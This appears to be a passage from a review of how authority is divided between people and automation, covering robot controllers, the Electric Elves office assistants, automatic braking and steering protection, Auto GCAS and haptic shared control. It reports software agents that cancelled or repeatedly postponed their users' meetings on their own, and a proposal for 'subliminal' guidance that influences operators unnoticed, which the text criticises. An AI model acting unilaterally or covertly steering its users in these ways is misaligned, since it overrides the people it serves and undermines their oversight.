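| Operator moves the joystick | Access | Preemptability | Wheel has two users | Operator steers; robot resumes when she lets go |
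| Operator breaches the safety distance | Access | Preemptability | Safety distance is absent but in use | None possible with these rights |
| Controller changes the rights | Preemptability | Access | Same conflict | Robot makes an emergency manoeuvre |
| Robot restores the safety distance | Preemptability | Access | None | Robot lets go; operator steers |

The operator wins the first conflict because she holds preemptability. The robot can no longer carry out its plan because it has lost the wheel, but the planner succeeds on its first search. The operator steers where she wants, and the robot sets off for WP-Goal again as soon as she releases the joystick, without any change in either one's rights.

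This solution gives the robot a consistent plan but may still cause an automation surprise for the operator. In the battery experiment, the robot behaved in almost exactly this way, rolling off towards its own destination whenever the operator let go, and most participants could not work out why. The planner would therefore need to include a message to the operator even when it leaves authority unchanged.

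The second conflict begins when the operator drives too close to something. Because the robot has only access, it would have to wait for her to release the wheel, so the first search fails. The controller then raises the robot's right from access to preemptability and afterwards lowers the operator's from preemptability to access. Between the two changes, each agent can take the wheel from the other, a competitive state that Mercier and colleagues call dangerous. The robot is guaranteed to keep the wheel only after the second change.

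Restoring the safety distance is now a separate goal, and the planner assigns it to an emergency navigation task. Unlike ordinary navigation, this task does not require a safe distance to start, because its purpose is to restore one.

Once the robot is clear, it releases the wheel and the operator carries on, but according to the French article, the rights do not change back. At the start of the mission the operator could take the wheel at any moment. Now she has to wait until the robot is not using it. Suppose she later lets go and the robot sets off for WP-Goal. If she then notices a ditch in its path, her joystick will not work, although it would have earlier. In their English paper, Mercier and colleagues describe the robot's gain of authority as temporary, but they include no step that reverses it.

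The emergency manoeuvre closely resembles automatic emergency braking, and a designer could achieve it with a preset rule that lets the robot steer whenever someone breaches the safety distance. The controller's advantage is that nobody has to write that rule, because the planner works out the remedy from its descriptions of tasks and resources. In principle, it could also find a remedy for a combination of events that no designer had listed. The lasting change in the operator's rights is less clearly an advantage.

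### What the group's experiment tested

Mercier and colleagues wrote software to run the controller's Petri nets, building on an open-source editor. It can add and remove nets during a mission and exchange data with the robot's other programs. They also drew the resource graph for the battery failure, which is a destruction conflict over energy. The graph contains two separate goals, getting the robot back to base and restoring the operator's awareness of the situation. The first requires the robot to take over driving from the operator, and the second requires the message that replaces her video. The graph no longer includes the operator's goal of identifying the target.

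The experiment with 12 participants tested the message, not the reallocation of authority. Two participants kept the robot near the target after reading the message, although the rights in the graph would have let the robot take the wheel from them and keep it. So either those rights were not in force or the robot did not use them.

In future experiments, Mercier and colleagues wanted to test whether the robot could adapt its plan when an operator took over unexpectedly, as in the first half of the steering example. They also wanted to test whether it could take authority when the operator did nothing or disappeared, leaving nobody in control.

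They claim that their earlier experiment, without the message, established conflict as a valid trigger for redistributing authority. It showed that operators in a conflict often misunderstand what is happening, which is a good reason for a controller to intervene then. But nobody's authority changed in that experiment either, so it provides no evidence that changing authority would have helped.

### Transferring control by expected value

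A system can also choose whether the person or the machine should have control by estimating which choice is likely to turn out best. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes one such system, Electric Elves, which a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each member had a software assistant, named Friday, that rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered meals. Its hardest regular decision was whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday but might not reply, which could leave colleagues waiting in the meeting room.

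In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past choices when to ask and when to act alone. If it asked and got no reply, it waited indefinitely, wasting other people's time. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another cancelled its user's meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from its training examples. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

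These failures are good evidence against using a single rule for handing over a decision. Waiting indefinitely was wrong when the user's colleagues were waiting too, and the five-minute limit was wrong when Friday was likely to make a serious mistake. Scerri and colleagues replaced the rule with *transfer-of-control strategies*, sequences of steps such as asking the user, waiting a set time, postponing the meeting and then deciding without her.

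To compare strategies, they calculate the expected value of each. Let P(t) be the probability density of the user replying at time t, and let N(T) be the probability that she has not replied by time T. Let Q_H(t) and Q_A(t) be the expected quality of the user's decision and of the machine's, allowing for the chance and the cost of a mistake. W(t) is the cost of leaving the decision unmade until t. If the machine asks the user and takes the decision back at time T, the expected value is:

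EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + N(T) [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

The first term covers the cases in which the user replies in time, and the second covers those in which she doesn't. Suppose her decision is worth 10 points and the machine's is worth 6, and that each minute of waiting costs the same. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users replied in five minutes on average at their desks and in an hour when Friday reached them on a handheld computer. If the chance of a reply in the next minute never changes, the formula gives these values:

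| Situation | Machine decides at once | Ask, then decide after 5 minutes | Ask and wait for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| At her desk, waiting costs 0.5 points a minute | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| At her desk, waiting costs 1 point a minute | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Away from her desk, waiting costs 0.5 points a minute | 6.0 | 3.9 | −20.0 |

The best choice changes when the user leaves her desk, although neither she nor the machine has become any better at the decision. Scerri and colleagues also show that the machine should take a decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the extra quality of the user's answer. In the first row, a further wait loses 2.5 points on average and her answer is worth 4 points more, so the machine should keep waiting however long it has already waited. If the loss accelerates, as it does when a roomful of people is getting impatient, the machine may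 reach a point where it should stop waiting.

Postponing the meeting gives the user more time to reply, and it is most useful when she is moderately likely to do so. The delay achieves nothing if she almost certainly won't reply, and it is unnecessary if she is about to reply anyway. Each postponement also annoys the other participants more than the last, so no fixed number is right for every case.

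In the deployed system, the assistants chose their steps with a Markov decision process, a standard method for finding the best action in each state when the consequences are uncertain. Scerri and colleagues report that the assistants made many thousands of consistently sensible decisions this way over several months. That is a longer trial in real use than any the Toulouse group reported for its controller. But the developers were among the users and judged the results themselves, and a bad decision in their office meant a missed meeting. Replies also took minutes, hours or days, whereas an operator and a robot that disagree about steering have seconds.

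### What the two methods need to know

| | Resource-graph controller | Transfer by expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A consistent plan that keeps the goals if possible | The highest expected value for the team |
| What designers supply | Tasks, resources, constraints and initial rights | Reply times, decision quality and the costs of delay |
| If human and machine disagree | Existing rights decide, unless the planner has to change them | Whoever has control and answers first decides |

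Mercier and colleagues object that estimating the value of each strategy is subjective. In an office, one can at least measure how long people take to reply. In the steering example, one would have to estimate how well this operator is likely to steer near this obstacle compared with the robot. The resource graph needs no such estimates, since a safety distance is either intact or breached. But somebody still has to choose the distance and decide that a breach is serious enough to justify taking over the steering, and those judgements are also subjective, even when they are built into the constraints.

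A bigger gap in the expected-value method is that it doesn't handle disagreement. The process ends once the agent in control has made the decision, and the machine never compares its own answer with the user's. In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) criticised earlier planning methods for assuming that human decisions are infallible, and argued that time-critical work requires a way to resolve inconsistencies between people and agents. This criticism is slightly too strong for the formula above, because a user who often makes mistakes has a lower Q_H, so the machine will ask her less often. But if it does ask her and she gets it wrong, the formula gives it no way to challenge her decision. Schurr and his co-authors later built a model that detects such inconsistencies, the same model in which Mercier and colleagues found no rule on priority.

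Electric Elves also provided a little evidence for preset authority. Its controller adapted to circumstances thousands of times, but once the system was in use, people sometimes wanted to be certain that a particular decision would come to them, whatever the calculation recommended. Scerri and colleagues therefore added safety constraints that let users forbid or require an action, and that the controller could not change.

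### Who decides when authority should change

The Toulouse group's design lacks what the group calls *meta-authority*, the criteria that justify an agent's gain or loss of authority over a resource. Mercier and colleagues expected future experiments to clarify these criteria. In the existing procedure, authority can change whenever the planner finds no plan that respects existing rights. This is a weak test, since the cause of the failure may be an imminent collision or merely two goals that are hard to combine. Goals are resources too, so the second search could apparently change the robot's authority over goals the operator has set.

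The procedure also gives no weight to the operator's persistence. On the Lion Air flight, a controller like the Toulouse one would have treated each of the captain's trim inputs as a new conflict over the stabiliser and resolved it with the same rights and the same false reading. If it had classed the high angle-of-attack reading as a breached constraint, it could have given the automation more authority. Mercier and colleagues rightly complained that designers often neglect the operator's fallibility. Their controller can override the operator for breaching a constraint, but it has no step in which the operator's opposition makes the robot recheck its estimate of the situation.

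The controller is also part of the robot, so one side of the dispute runs the procedure that settles it. The designers wrote that procedure in advance. They chose the constraints, the initial rights and the order of the three searches, none of which change because the operator disagrees. The design therefore still presets authority, but it does so through the rule for when control may shift instead of a fixed rule about who has control.

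The return of control needs a separate rule. *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming*, a position paper (Palanque, November 2025), treats the allocation of authority and the transition of control as separate design questions. Authority may be static or may adapt to changes in context or workload. Designers must also specify who can take over control, hand it back or share it, and an agent may start such a transition without having authority. An agent may also release control and let another agent, which has authority, decide who gets it next. The distinction fits the end of the steering example, where the operator gets the wheel back but the robot keeps the right to take it. The paper offers a way to describe such designs but does not test a controller.

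A planner is harder to validate than a fixed rule. Mercier and colleagues doubted that the learning agents of Scerri and colleagues suited critical systems, because the agents' behavior in unexpected situations is hard to validate. Their own planner raises a similar difficulty because it composes new plans during the mission. Engineers can check the six possible authority states in advance and prove, for example, that the robot and the operator never both lose access to the wheel, but this would not show that the robot should take the wheel on a particular occasion.

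Verification gets harder with more agents. Palanque gives the example of an airliner on which the autopilot and the flight warning system both work with the captain and the first officer. Four agents form six pairs, so a Toulouse-style controller would need six authority relations for every resource that all four could use. Palanque regards verification as one of the main problems for such systems and recommends Petri nets for it. He also warns that software complexity tends to cause failures, and advises designers of critical systems to stay with older technology until engineers have hardened the newer technology.

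Mercier and colleagues also expected problems with gaining operators' acceptance and keeping them aware of the situation while a robot takes over what they are controlling. They mention "subliminal" guidance as a possible remedy, which would influence the operator's actions without disturbing her. This would be a strange addition to a controller whose tested function is to explain the robot's behaviour. An operator who doesn't notice that the machine is influencing her choices is in much the same position as a pilot whose autopilot has changed mode without alerting him.

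## When a machine should warn, resist or take over

The Toulouse controller could take the steering from an operator, but its designers had not settled what would justify doing so. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) address that question by considering how often the human and the machine are likely to be wrong, using examples from driving. A driver may overlook a danger, misread it, or understand it but have no time to react. Inagaki and Sheridan therefore defend *machine-initiated trading of authority*, in which the machine takes control temporarily without being told to, even in a car where the driver is otherwise meant to be in command.

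A driver may fail to do something necessary, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply, or she may start something dangerous, such as changing lanes into the path of a faster car. A machine that brakes for her does something she failed to do, whereas one that prevents the lane change stops her from doing what she wants.

### When the driver fails to brake

Suppose a car's computer monitors the traffic. If it classifies the situation as dangerous, it checks whether the driver is braking. If she isn't, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes. It can be wrong about the traffic, the driver or both.

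In Inagaki and Sheridan's notation, U is an unsafe situation and S a safe one. A means that the driver is taking the necessary action, and NA that she is not. Quotation marks indicate the computer's classification, which may differ from the truth. The model needs four probabilities:

- P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer classes a dangerous situation as dangerous.
- P("U"|S) is the probability that it classes a safe situation as dangerous.
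- P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it correctly registers that the driver is not braking.
- P(IA|warning) is the probability that the driver initiates the action, here by braking in time, after a warning.

A warning prevents an accident only if the computer recognises the danger, registers that the driver is not braking, and gets her to brake. If the computer's two checks fail independently of each other, the probability of all three is:

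P(warning prevents the accident) = P("U"|U) · P("NA"|NA) · P(IA|warning)

Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response, so the last factor disappears:

P(braking prevents the accident) = P("U"|U) · P("NA"|NA)

Either system intervenes wrongly when the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one and correctly registers that the driver is not braking:

P(false intervention) = P("U"|S) · P("NA"|NA)

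In this model, automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning because P(IA|warning) cannot exceed 1. The model assumes that the brakes work and that braking is enough to avoid the collision, which may be false on ice.

As an illustration, suppose the computer detects 98% of dangerous situations and wrongly classes 1% of safe ones as dangerous. When a driver is not braking, it detects this 99% of the time, and drivers respond in time to 80% of warnings. Out of 100,000 situations in which the driver is not braking, 100 are dangerous.

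| | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented | 78 | 97 |
| Accidents not prevented | 22 | 3 |
| False interventions | 989 | 989 |

Both systems intervene wrongly about ten times for every real danger they detect. The computer judges about 99% of safe situations correctly, but safe situations are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small error rate produces many wrong interventions.

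### What a false brake costs

In this example, automatic braking prevents 19 more accidents than the warning but turns 989 false warnings into false brakes, about 51 for each extra accident prevented. Automatic braking is therefore better only if the extra harm from a false brake, compared with a false warning, is on average less than about a fiftieth of the harm from an accident.

The main danger of a false brake is that the car behind runs into the braking car. If this happened once in 200 false brakes, and the collisions were as bad as the accidents prevented, automatic braking would cause about five accidents, fewer than the 19 it prevents. If it happened once in 20, automatic braking would cause about 49. The net benefit therefore depends on the traffic behind, which the formulas leave out. A car that also monitored the road behind it could take this traffic into account.

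A less serious error occurs when the driver is already braking but the computer fails to register it, so the system intervenes unnecessarily. A warning would be annoying, while automatic braking might only slow the car harder than she expected. Inagaki and Sheridan expect the error to be rare, because a car can easily detect that its driver is pressing the brake pedal.

The example assumes the same false-alarm rate for both systems, which is unfair to automatic braking. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that the computer can reduce false alarms by waiting to collect more information, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. Automatic brakes can wait longer because they don't need the driver to react. If waiting cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% without reducing detection, the system would brake unnecessarily about 99 times instead of 989.

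A designer can also combine an early warning with late braking. In the example, drivers would respond to the warning in 78 of the 97 dangerous situations that the computer handled correctly, and the brakes would deal with the other 19. The driver would remain in command in most emergencies, and the machine would take over only if the driver did not respond to the warning.

### When the driver starts the wrong manoeuvre

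To stop a dangerous lane change, the computer reverses the order of its checks. It first looks for signs that the driver is about to change lanes, then checks whether the other lane is clear. A now means the driver is starting the lane change, and BO means she is breaking it off.

The computer can intervene in three ways. It can sound a warning, or it can make the steering wheel stiffer, which is a soft protection because the driver can still turn the wheel with more force. With hard protection, the car ignores her steering for a while. The probabilities of preventing an accident are:

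- Warning: P("A"|A) · P("U"|U) · P(BO|warning)
- Soft protection: P("A"|A) · P("U"|U) · P(BO|soft protection)
- Hard protection: P("A"|A) · P("U"|U)

Hard protection prevents at least as many accidents as warnings or resistance because the driver cannot refuse it. All three oppose a safe lane change with the same probability, P("A"|A) · P("U"|S), but a driver can ignore a false warning or push through false resistance. False hard protection makes her miss her chance to change lanes, which could matter a great deal if she was trying to avoid something in front of her.

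Detecting a lane change early is harder than detecting a foot on the brake. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* describes a method based on how often truck drivers look in the side mirror. In simulator data, these looks became much more frequent about ten seconds before a lane change. But a driver with no intention of changing lanes may also check the mirrors often because traffic is heavy.

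If the computer wrongly detects a lane change, it may intervene when there is none. The probability of this is P("A"|NA) · P("U"|S) when the other lane is clear and P("A"|NA) · P("U"|U) when it is not. A false warning would annoy the driver, but she might not notice stiffer or disconnected steering unless she turned the wheel. Inagaki and Sheridan count this as an advantage of protection without an alert. Such protection also creates the kind of hidden change that caused trouble for the Ressac team, since the driver may discover it only when she suddenly needs to steer.

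### Simulator tests of warnings and protection

Itoh reports an experiment on soft protection in which ten drivers faced each of four situations. The number of accidents depended heavily on what they could see:

| Situation | No help | Warning | Soft protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car in the blind spot | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| A car that is hard to see | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A car in the blind spot and another in the mirror | 1 | 0 | 1 |
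| A car in the blind spot and another far back in the mirror | 7 | 0 | 1 |

Warnings and soft protection both reduced accidents, from 18 in 40 trials without help to four with warnings and two with soft protection. The difference between four and two is too small to show which works better. Itoh suggests that a driver who crashed despite the soft protection thought the wheel had stiffened because of the car in the mirror and did not realise that there was another in the blind spot. Drivers can't tell from a stiff wheel which car they are about to hit. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, similarly conclude that a driver's incorrect reasoning can make soft protection less effective.

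Hard protection removes that opportunity for error, but Inagaki and Sheridan report that participants in earlier experiments did not fully accept it against a lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning. Participants readily accepted automatic braking. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but resent one that stops them from doing what they want. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai offer another explanation in *Support by Warning or by Action* (2007), reporting that drivers accepted machine-initiated action as long as it could not produce an automation surprise.

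Drivers accepted hard protection more readily in a later experiment. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared all three methods when a car was in the blind spot. Hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two methods. The earlier test of hard protection had used a faster vehicle approaching from behind, which a driver might see and judge for herself. People may be more willing to give up control when they know the machine can detect something they cannot, but neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

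In the experiments behind Inagaki and Sheridan's account of acceptance, the computer never made a mistake, so the results show how drivers feel about a machine that overrules them correctly. They provide little evidence of how drivers would feel about a machine that had blocked several safe lane changes.

Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, show how much depends on the dangers a system can detect. In their first experiment, 24 drivers had soft protection and 24 had hard protection. Both systems could detect a car in the blind spot but not a fast car approaching from further back. In some trials, the car ahead also stopped suddenly after the driver or the system had abandoned a lane change. In a second experiment, with ten drivers in each group, the researchers widened the systems' detection range and used only hazards within it.

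| Steering aid | Collisions with some hazards beyond the system's abilities | Collisions with all hazards within its abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not tested | 27 of 40 |
| Soft protection | 39 of 96 | 10 of 40 |
| Hard protection | 43 of 96 | 0 of 40 |
| Soft or hard, depending on the hazard | Not tested | 5 of 40 |

Hard protection worked perfectly when the system could detect every danger, but was no better than soft protection when it could not. The formulas account for missed dangers through P("U"|U), but they assume that blocking the lane change prevents the accident. They do not cover a car that avoids one collision only to face another in its original lane. The first experiment had no group driving without help, so it cannot show whether either system made those situations worse.

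The mixed system used hard protection for a car in the blind spot and different amounts of steering resistance elsewhere. Drivers trusted it more than hard protection alone. Muslim and Itoh also say that it performed significantly better than soft protection, but it had five collisions in 40 trials and soft protection had ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Whether the model's assumptions hold

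Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer's check of the traffic and its check of the driver fail independently. This assumption hardly affects the results for braking. With the figures above, automatic braking would prevent between 97 and 98 of the 100 accidents however strongly the two checks depended on each other. It would intervene falsely at most 999 times, compared with 989 if the checks are independent.

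The independence assumption matters more for lane changes. Suppose the computer mistakes ordinary mirror-checking for the start of a lane change 5% of the time and classifies a clear lane as dangerous 1% of the time. If these errors are independent, they coincide five times in 10,000. If the computer makes the first error whenever it makes the second, they coincide 100 times in 10,000. Some dependence is plausible because heavy traffic makes drivers check their mirrors more and makes it harder for the computer to determine whether there is room. Inagaki and Sheridan's conclusion that this combination of errors is negligible therefore needs evidence from real traffic.

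More seriously, the model treats the driver's behaviour as fixed. In the braking example, about 91% of warnings are false, or ten for every true one. Besides annoying the driver, each false warning may make her less likely to respond to the next real one. If her response rate fell from 80% to 50%, warnings would prevent 49 accidents instead of 78.

Drivers can also become too dependent on warnings. Itoh describes an experiment in which some drivers who received early alarms began to wait for the alarm instead of braking when a situation looked dangerous. When the alarm failed, they braked significantly later. Itoh and Inagaki tried to avoid this by setting the alarm to each driver's usual braking time. When the car ahead braked very hard and the driver was distracted, there were ten collisions in 200 trials without an alarm, none with an early alarm and three with the personalised one, so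 the early alarm was safer as long as it worked. But drivers with the personalised alarm braked at about the same time as they did without one, which suggests that they had not learned to wait for it.

Automatic braking could have a similar effect. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, distinguishes overtrust, which is wrongly believing a system is trustworthy, from overreliance, which is acting on that belief. He doubts that drivers would rely too much on emergency braking, because they rarely see it work and it acts for only a few seconds, too short for them to do anything else. But a driver who believes the car will brake for her could look at her phone for the whole journey, even if the automatic brakes never activate.

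In the illustrative example, drivers would have to become much less attentive to cancel the benefit of automatic braking. About 3% of dangerous situations end in accidents with automatic braking, compared with about 22% with warnings. The number of dangerous situations in which the driver failed to brake would have to rise from 100 to about 750 before automatic braking allowed as many accidents as warnings had. This calculation leaves out collisions caused by false braking and assumes that the computer detects the additional dangers equally well.

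Drivers can also learn to work with a system. Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, had 42 people use the mixed steering system in weekly simulator sessions. In the first session, without the system, they crashed in 77 of 168 hazardous manoeuvres. The number fell to 26 when they first used the system, then to eight after they studied an illustrated manual and none after practical training. Nine of the 26 crashes involved a car in the blind spot. The system had full control of the steering in these cases, but the drivers still controlled the speed and could undermine its protection that way.

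The study cannot show how much of the fall to zero came from training and how much from repetition, because participants met the same four kinds of hazard every week and no comparison group kept using the system without training. The researchers counted a crash whenever the calculated time to collision fell below one second, and participants neither saw nor felt the impact. Ordinary car owners may face one such emergency in several years and get no practice.

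### Automatic emergency braking in cars

Japanese regulators once restricted automatic braking because drivers might rely on it too much. Itoh wrote in 2008 that Japan prohibited automatic emergency braking intended to prevent a collision. Inagaki described in 2011 systems designed only to make a collision less severe. These systems tightened the seat belt and warned the driver, and braked automatically if the driver responded late. Japan has since made automatic emergency braking compulsory on new vehicles.

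The driver's power to override the brakes may be of little use in practice. The guidelines of Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a government programme with industry and universities, required that a driver be able to override an assistance system while it was operating. Inagaki considers this unrealistic for emergency braking, because the driver would have to notice the problem, judge it and intervene within a few seconds. In many cars, pressing the accelerator hard or steering sharply cancels the braking. These are reasonable signs that a driver has chosen another way to avoid a collision, but a startled driver may do either by accident. In simulator trials of automatic evasive steering, by contrast, some drivers held the wheel still and prevented the car from avoiding the obstacle.

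The 1% false-alarm rate in the illustrative example would be intolerable in a real car if it applied to every ordinary traffic situation. A manufacturer can reduce the rate by making the system brake later, but then the car may hit the obstacle at a lower speed instead of stopping in time. This is a practical reason to design a system to reduce the severity of collisions, apart from any concern about inattentive drivers.

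Complaints about cars that brake for no apparent reason can reveal a defect, but, like aviation accident reports, they do not give a failure rate. Researchers would need to know how many activations were false over a known amount of driving, what happened after each one, and whether drivers had changed their habits.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

The case for a takeover is simplest when the human is unconscious. A fighter pilot can black out in a hard turn, which makes a warning useless because P(IA|warning) is zero. Pilots may also become disoriented or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to this kind of accident.

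The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, in 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses the aircraft's position and performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If it is, the system rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

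The system can wait until the last moment because it doesn't have to allow for a pilot's reaction time. Earlier ground-warning systems did, so they often sounded when the pilot was still in control and flying low on purpose. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why the system's designers gave preventing nuisance warnings a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. A fighter pilot who is interrupted during ordinary low flying has a good reason to switch the system off, and it then can't prevent a crash.

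Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the system depended partly on whether it avoided such interruptions. It also depended on whether the recovery resembled what the pilots would have done, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the 2010 tests included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, and that engineers later adjusted the predictions and the recovery manoeuvre to extend protection and reduce nuisance activations.

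The designers had more difficulty deciding how a pilot should override the system. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists the pilot's ability to intervene among the basic requirements, along with avoiding injury, structural damage and uncontrollable flight. During development on a modified F-16, the test team initially let the pilot override the recovery at any time, but changed their minds after finding that the aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of height if the pilot moved the stick the wrong way for 0.3 seconds.

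In the revised test version, the pilot could not roll or yaw the aircraft during the recovery, but could still pull up harder, within limits, or cancel the recovery with a paddle switch on the control stick. This design combines hard protection with a deliberate override. A soft protection treats extra force as a decision to override, but a disoriented pilot may pull hard in the wrong direction without intending to override anything. Pressing a separate switch is better evidence of intent, but the pilot has to know where it is and have time to use it.

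After the Nagoya crash, investigators favoured nearly the opposite remedy, which was to let force on the controls disconnect the autopilot. But that crew had many seconds to oppose the autopilot deliberately. Auto GCAS acts when almost no height is left, so an accidental input during the recovery may be fatal.

The system has a good record, although published totals differ:

| Source | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
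|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 12 F-16s | 13 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | 11 | 12 |
| EurAsian Times | 12 F-16s and three F-22s | Not given |

Lockheed Martin's page is undated, and Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* probably gives an earlier count. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds the F-22s, one of which recovered in June 2020 after its pilot became disoriented over Alaska. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart, and it is hard to argue that either man should have kept control. In one case, the system activated at about 2,600 feet.

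The totals come largely from the system's developers and operator. Saves of this kind are still more convincing than most claims about prevented accidents, because the flight recorder can show that the aircraft was heading for the ground, the pilot did not respond effectively and the system recovered the aircraft automatically. The totals do not show how often the system activated unnecessarily or failed to prevent a crash. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of deaths from F-16s flying into the ground, but this is the developer's estimate, not a measured rate.

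Auto GCAS also makes an easier prediction than a car's computer does. The terrain is fixed and mapped, and a designer can calculate how much height the aircraft needs to recover. A car's computer has to predict what other drivers will do, often with another car close behind. The fighters' record is strong evidence that a machine should sometimes take control without asking, but a car designer cannot use it to estimate how often automatic braking will be wrong.

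## Sharing one control continuously between driver and machine

Automatic emergency braking and Auto GCAS take a control away from the human for a few seconds and then give it back. A designer can instead let human and machine act on the control together all the time. For example, a driver and a motor can both push on a steering wheel, and its position then depends on how hard each pushes. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank introduced the terms *sharing* control, for when human and computer work on the same task at the same time, and *trading* control, for when they work on it at different times.

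*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes two main forms of shared control. In *haptic shared control*, the steering wheel stays connected to the front wheels, and the driver feels the machine's contribution as torque in her hands. In *input mixing*, a computer combines her command with the machine's and sends the result to the front wheels, so the car may turn more or less than she steers. Haptic shared control resembles soft protection because the driver can overpower it, but it guides her throughout the drive, not only when the computer detects a danger. The Toulouse controller would have registered a preemption conflict for the whole journey, because the driver and the machine are always using the wheel at the same time.

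### The wheel as two springs

A simple model treats driver and machine as two springs, each pulling the wheel towards its own target angle. Let θh be the driver's target and θm the machine's, and let Kh and Km be the stiffness of the two springs in newton-metres per radian. When the wheel is at angle θ, the driver applies a torque of Kh·(θh − θ) and the machine applies Km·(θm − θ). The wheel comes to rest where the two torques cancel out:

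θ = (Kh·θh + Km·θm) / (Kh + Km)

This is a weighted average of the two targets, in which the machine's weight is Km / (Kh + Km). Suppose the driver wants to go straight on, at 0°, while the machine's target is 20° to the right, and her stiffness is 6 N·m/rad:

| Machine's stiffness (N·m/rad) | Machine's weight | Wheel rests at | Driver's torque at that angle | Torque she needs to keep the wheel at 0° |
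|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 5° | 0.52 N·m | 0.70 N·m |
| 18 | 75% | 15° | 1.57 N·m | 6.28 N·m |

The driver can raise her weight by gripping harder and tensing her arms, and lower it by relaxing, so she does not need a button to take or give up authority. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi, 2020) uses a fuller version of this model that includes damping, the wheel's inertia and forces from the road. It defines the level of authority by comparing the driver's stiffness and damping with the machine's.

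If Km is fixed, the wheel settles on the same compromise whether the driver or the machine is right. Suppose a pedestrian has stepped out and the car needs to turn by 20°. With a stiffness of 2, the machine achieves only a quarter of the turn. If it has misidentified a shadow as a pedestrian, a stiffness of 18 takes the wheel three-quarters of the way to the wrong angle unless the driver resists harder.

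A compromise can also be worse than either side's plan. If the driver steers left around an obstacle and the machine steers right with equal force, the car hits it. In a computer simulation by Izadi and colleagues, opposite commands cancelled out and the wheel stayed almost straight when the machine's stiffness was fixed. When the machine could lower its stiffness, the wheel turned and the two sides worked against each other much less. The simulation assumed that the driver's intended angle and arm stiffness were known, but a real car would have to estimate both.

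### Sharing against takeovers in one simulator

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared haptic shared control with two ways of trading control. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at 10 metres per second along a track with ten obstacles on its centreline. Obstacles came into view 40 metres ahead, which left about four seconds to avoid them. Participants knew that in each run two obstacles would be invisible to them and two others would be missing from the automation's data.

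Under "Autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel. Under "Active Safety", the driver steered and the automation took over when it predicted a collision. Under haptic shared control, both applied torque throughout. Each participant drove three runs with each scheme:

| Obstacles hit | Both could detect it | Only the automation could | Only the driver could | Total |
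|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 |

Haptic shared control had the fewest collisions, but the difference between six and ten was small and not statistically significant. The 19 collisions under Active Safety are the clearest result. The automation tried to steer around an obstacle the driver could not see, and drivers were often unwilling to let go of the wheel. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that a car whose steering wheel could be disconnected from its front wheels would behave very differently.

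The participants and the automation each avoided every obstacle they could detect when driving alone. They hit nine of the 594 obstacles that both could detect when they drove together, so sharing or trading control also created errors. With haptic shared control, they hit one of 198. If that rate held on real roads, the automation would prevent more collisions than it caused only if drivers alone missed more than about one obstacle in 190, ignoring obstacles that only the driver can detect. One collision is far too little data to establish that threshold, but the calculation shows why an experiment in which each side misses a fifth of the obstacles favours teamwork.

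*Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Mulder and Abbink that also found a moderate benefit. When drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact, they hit the obstacle in 15.2% of cases with haptic shared control and in 21.2% with manual steering.

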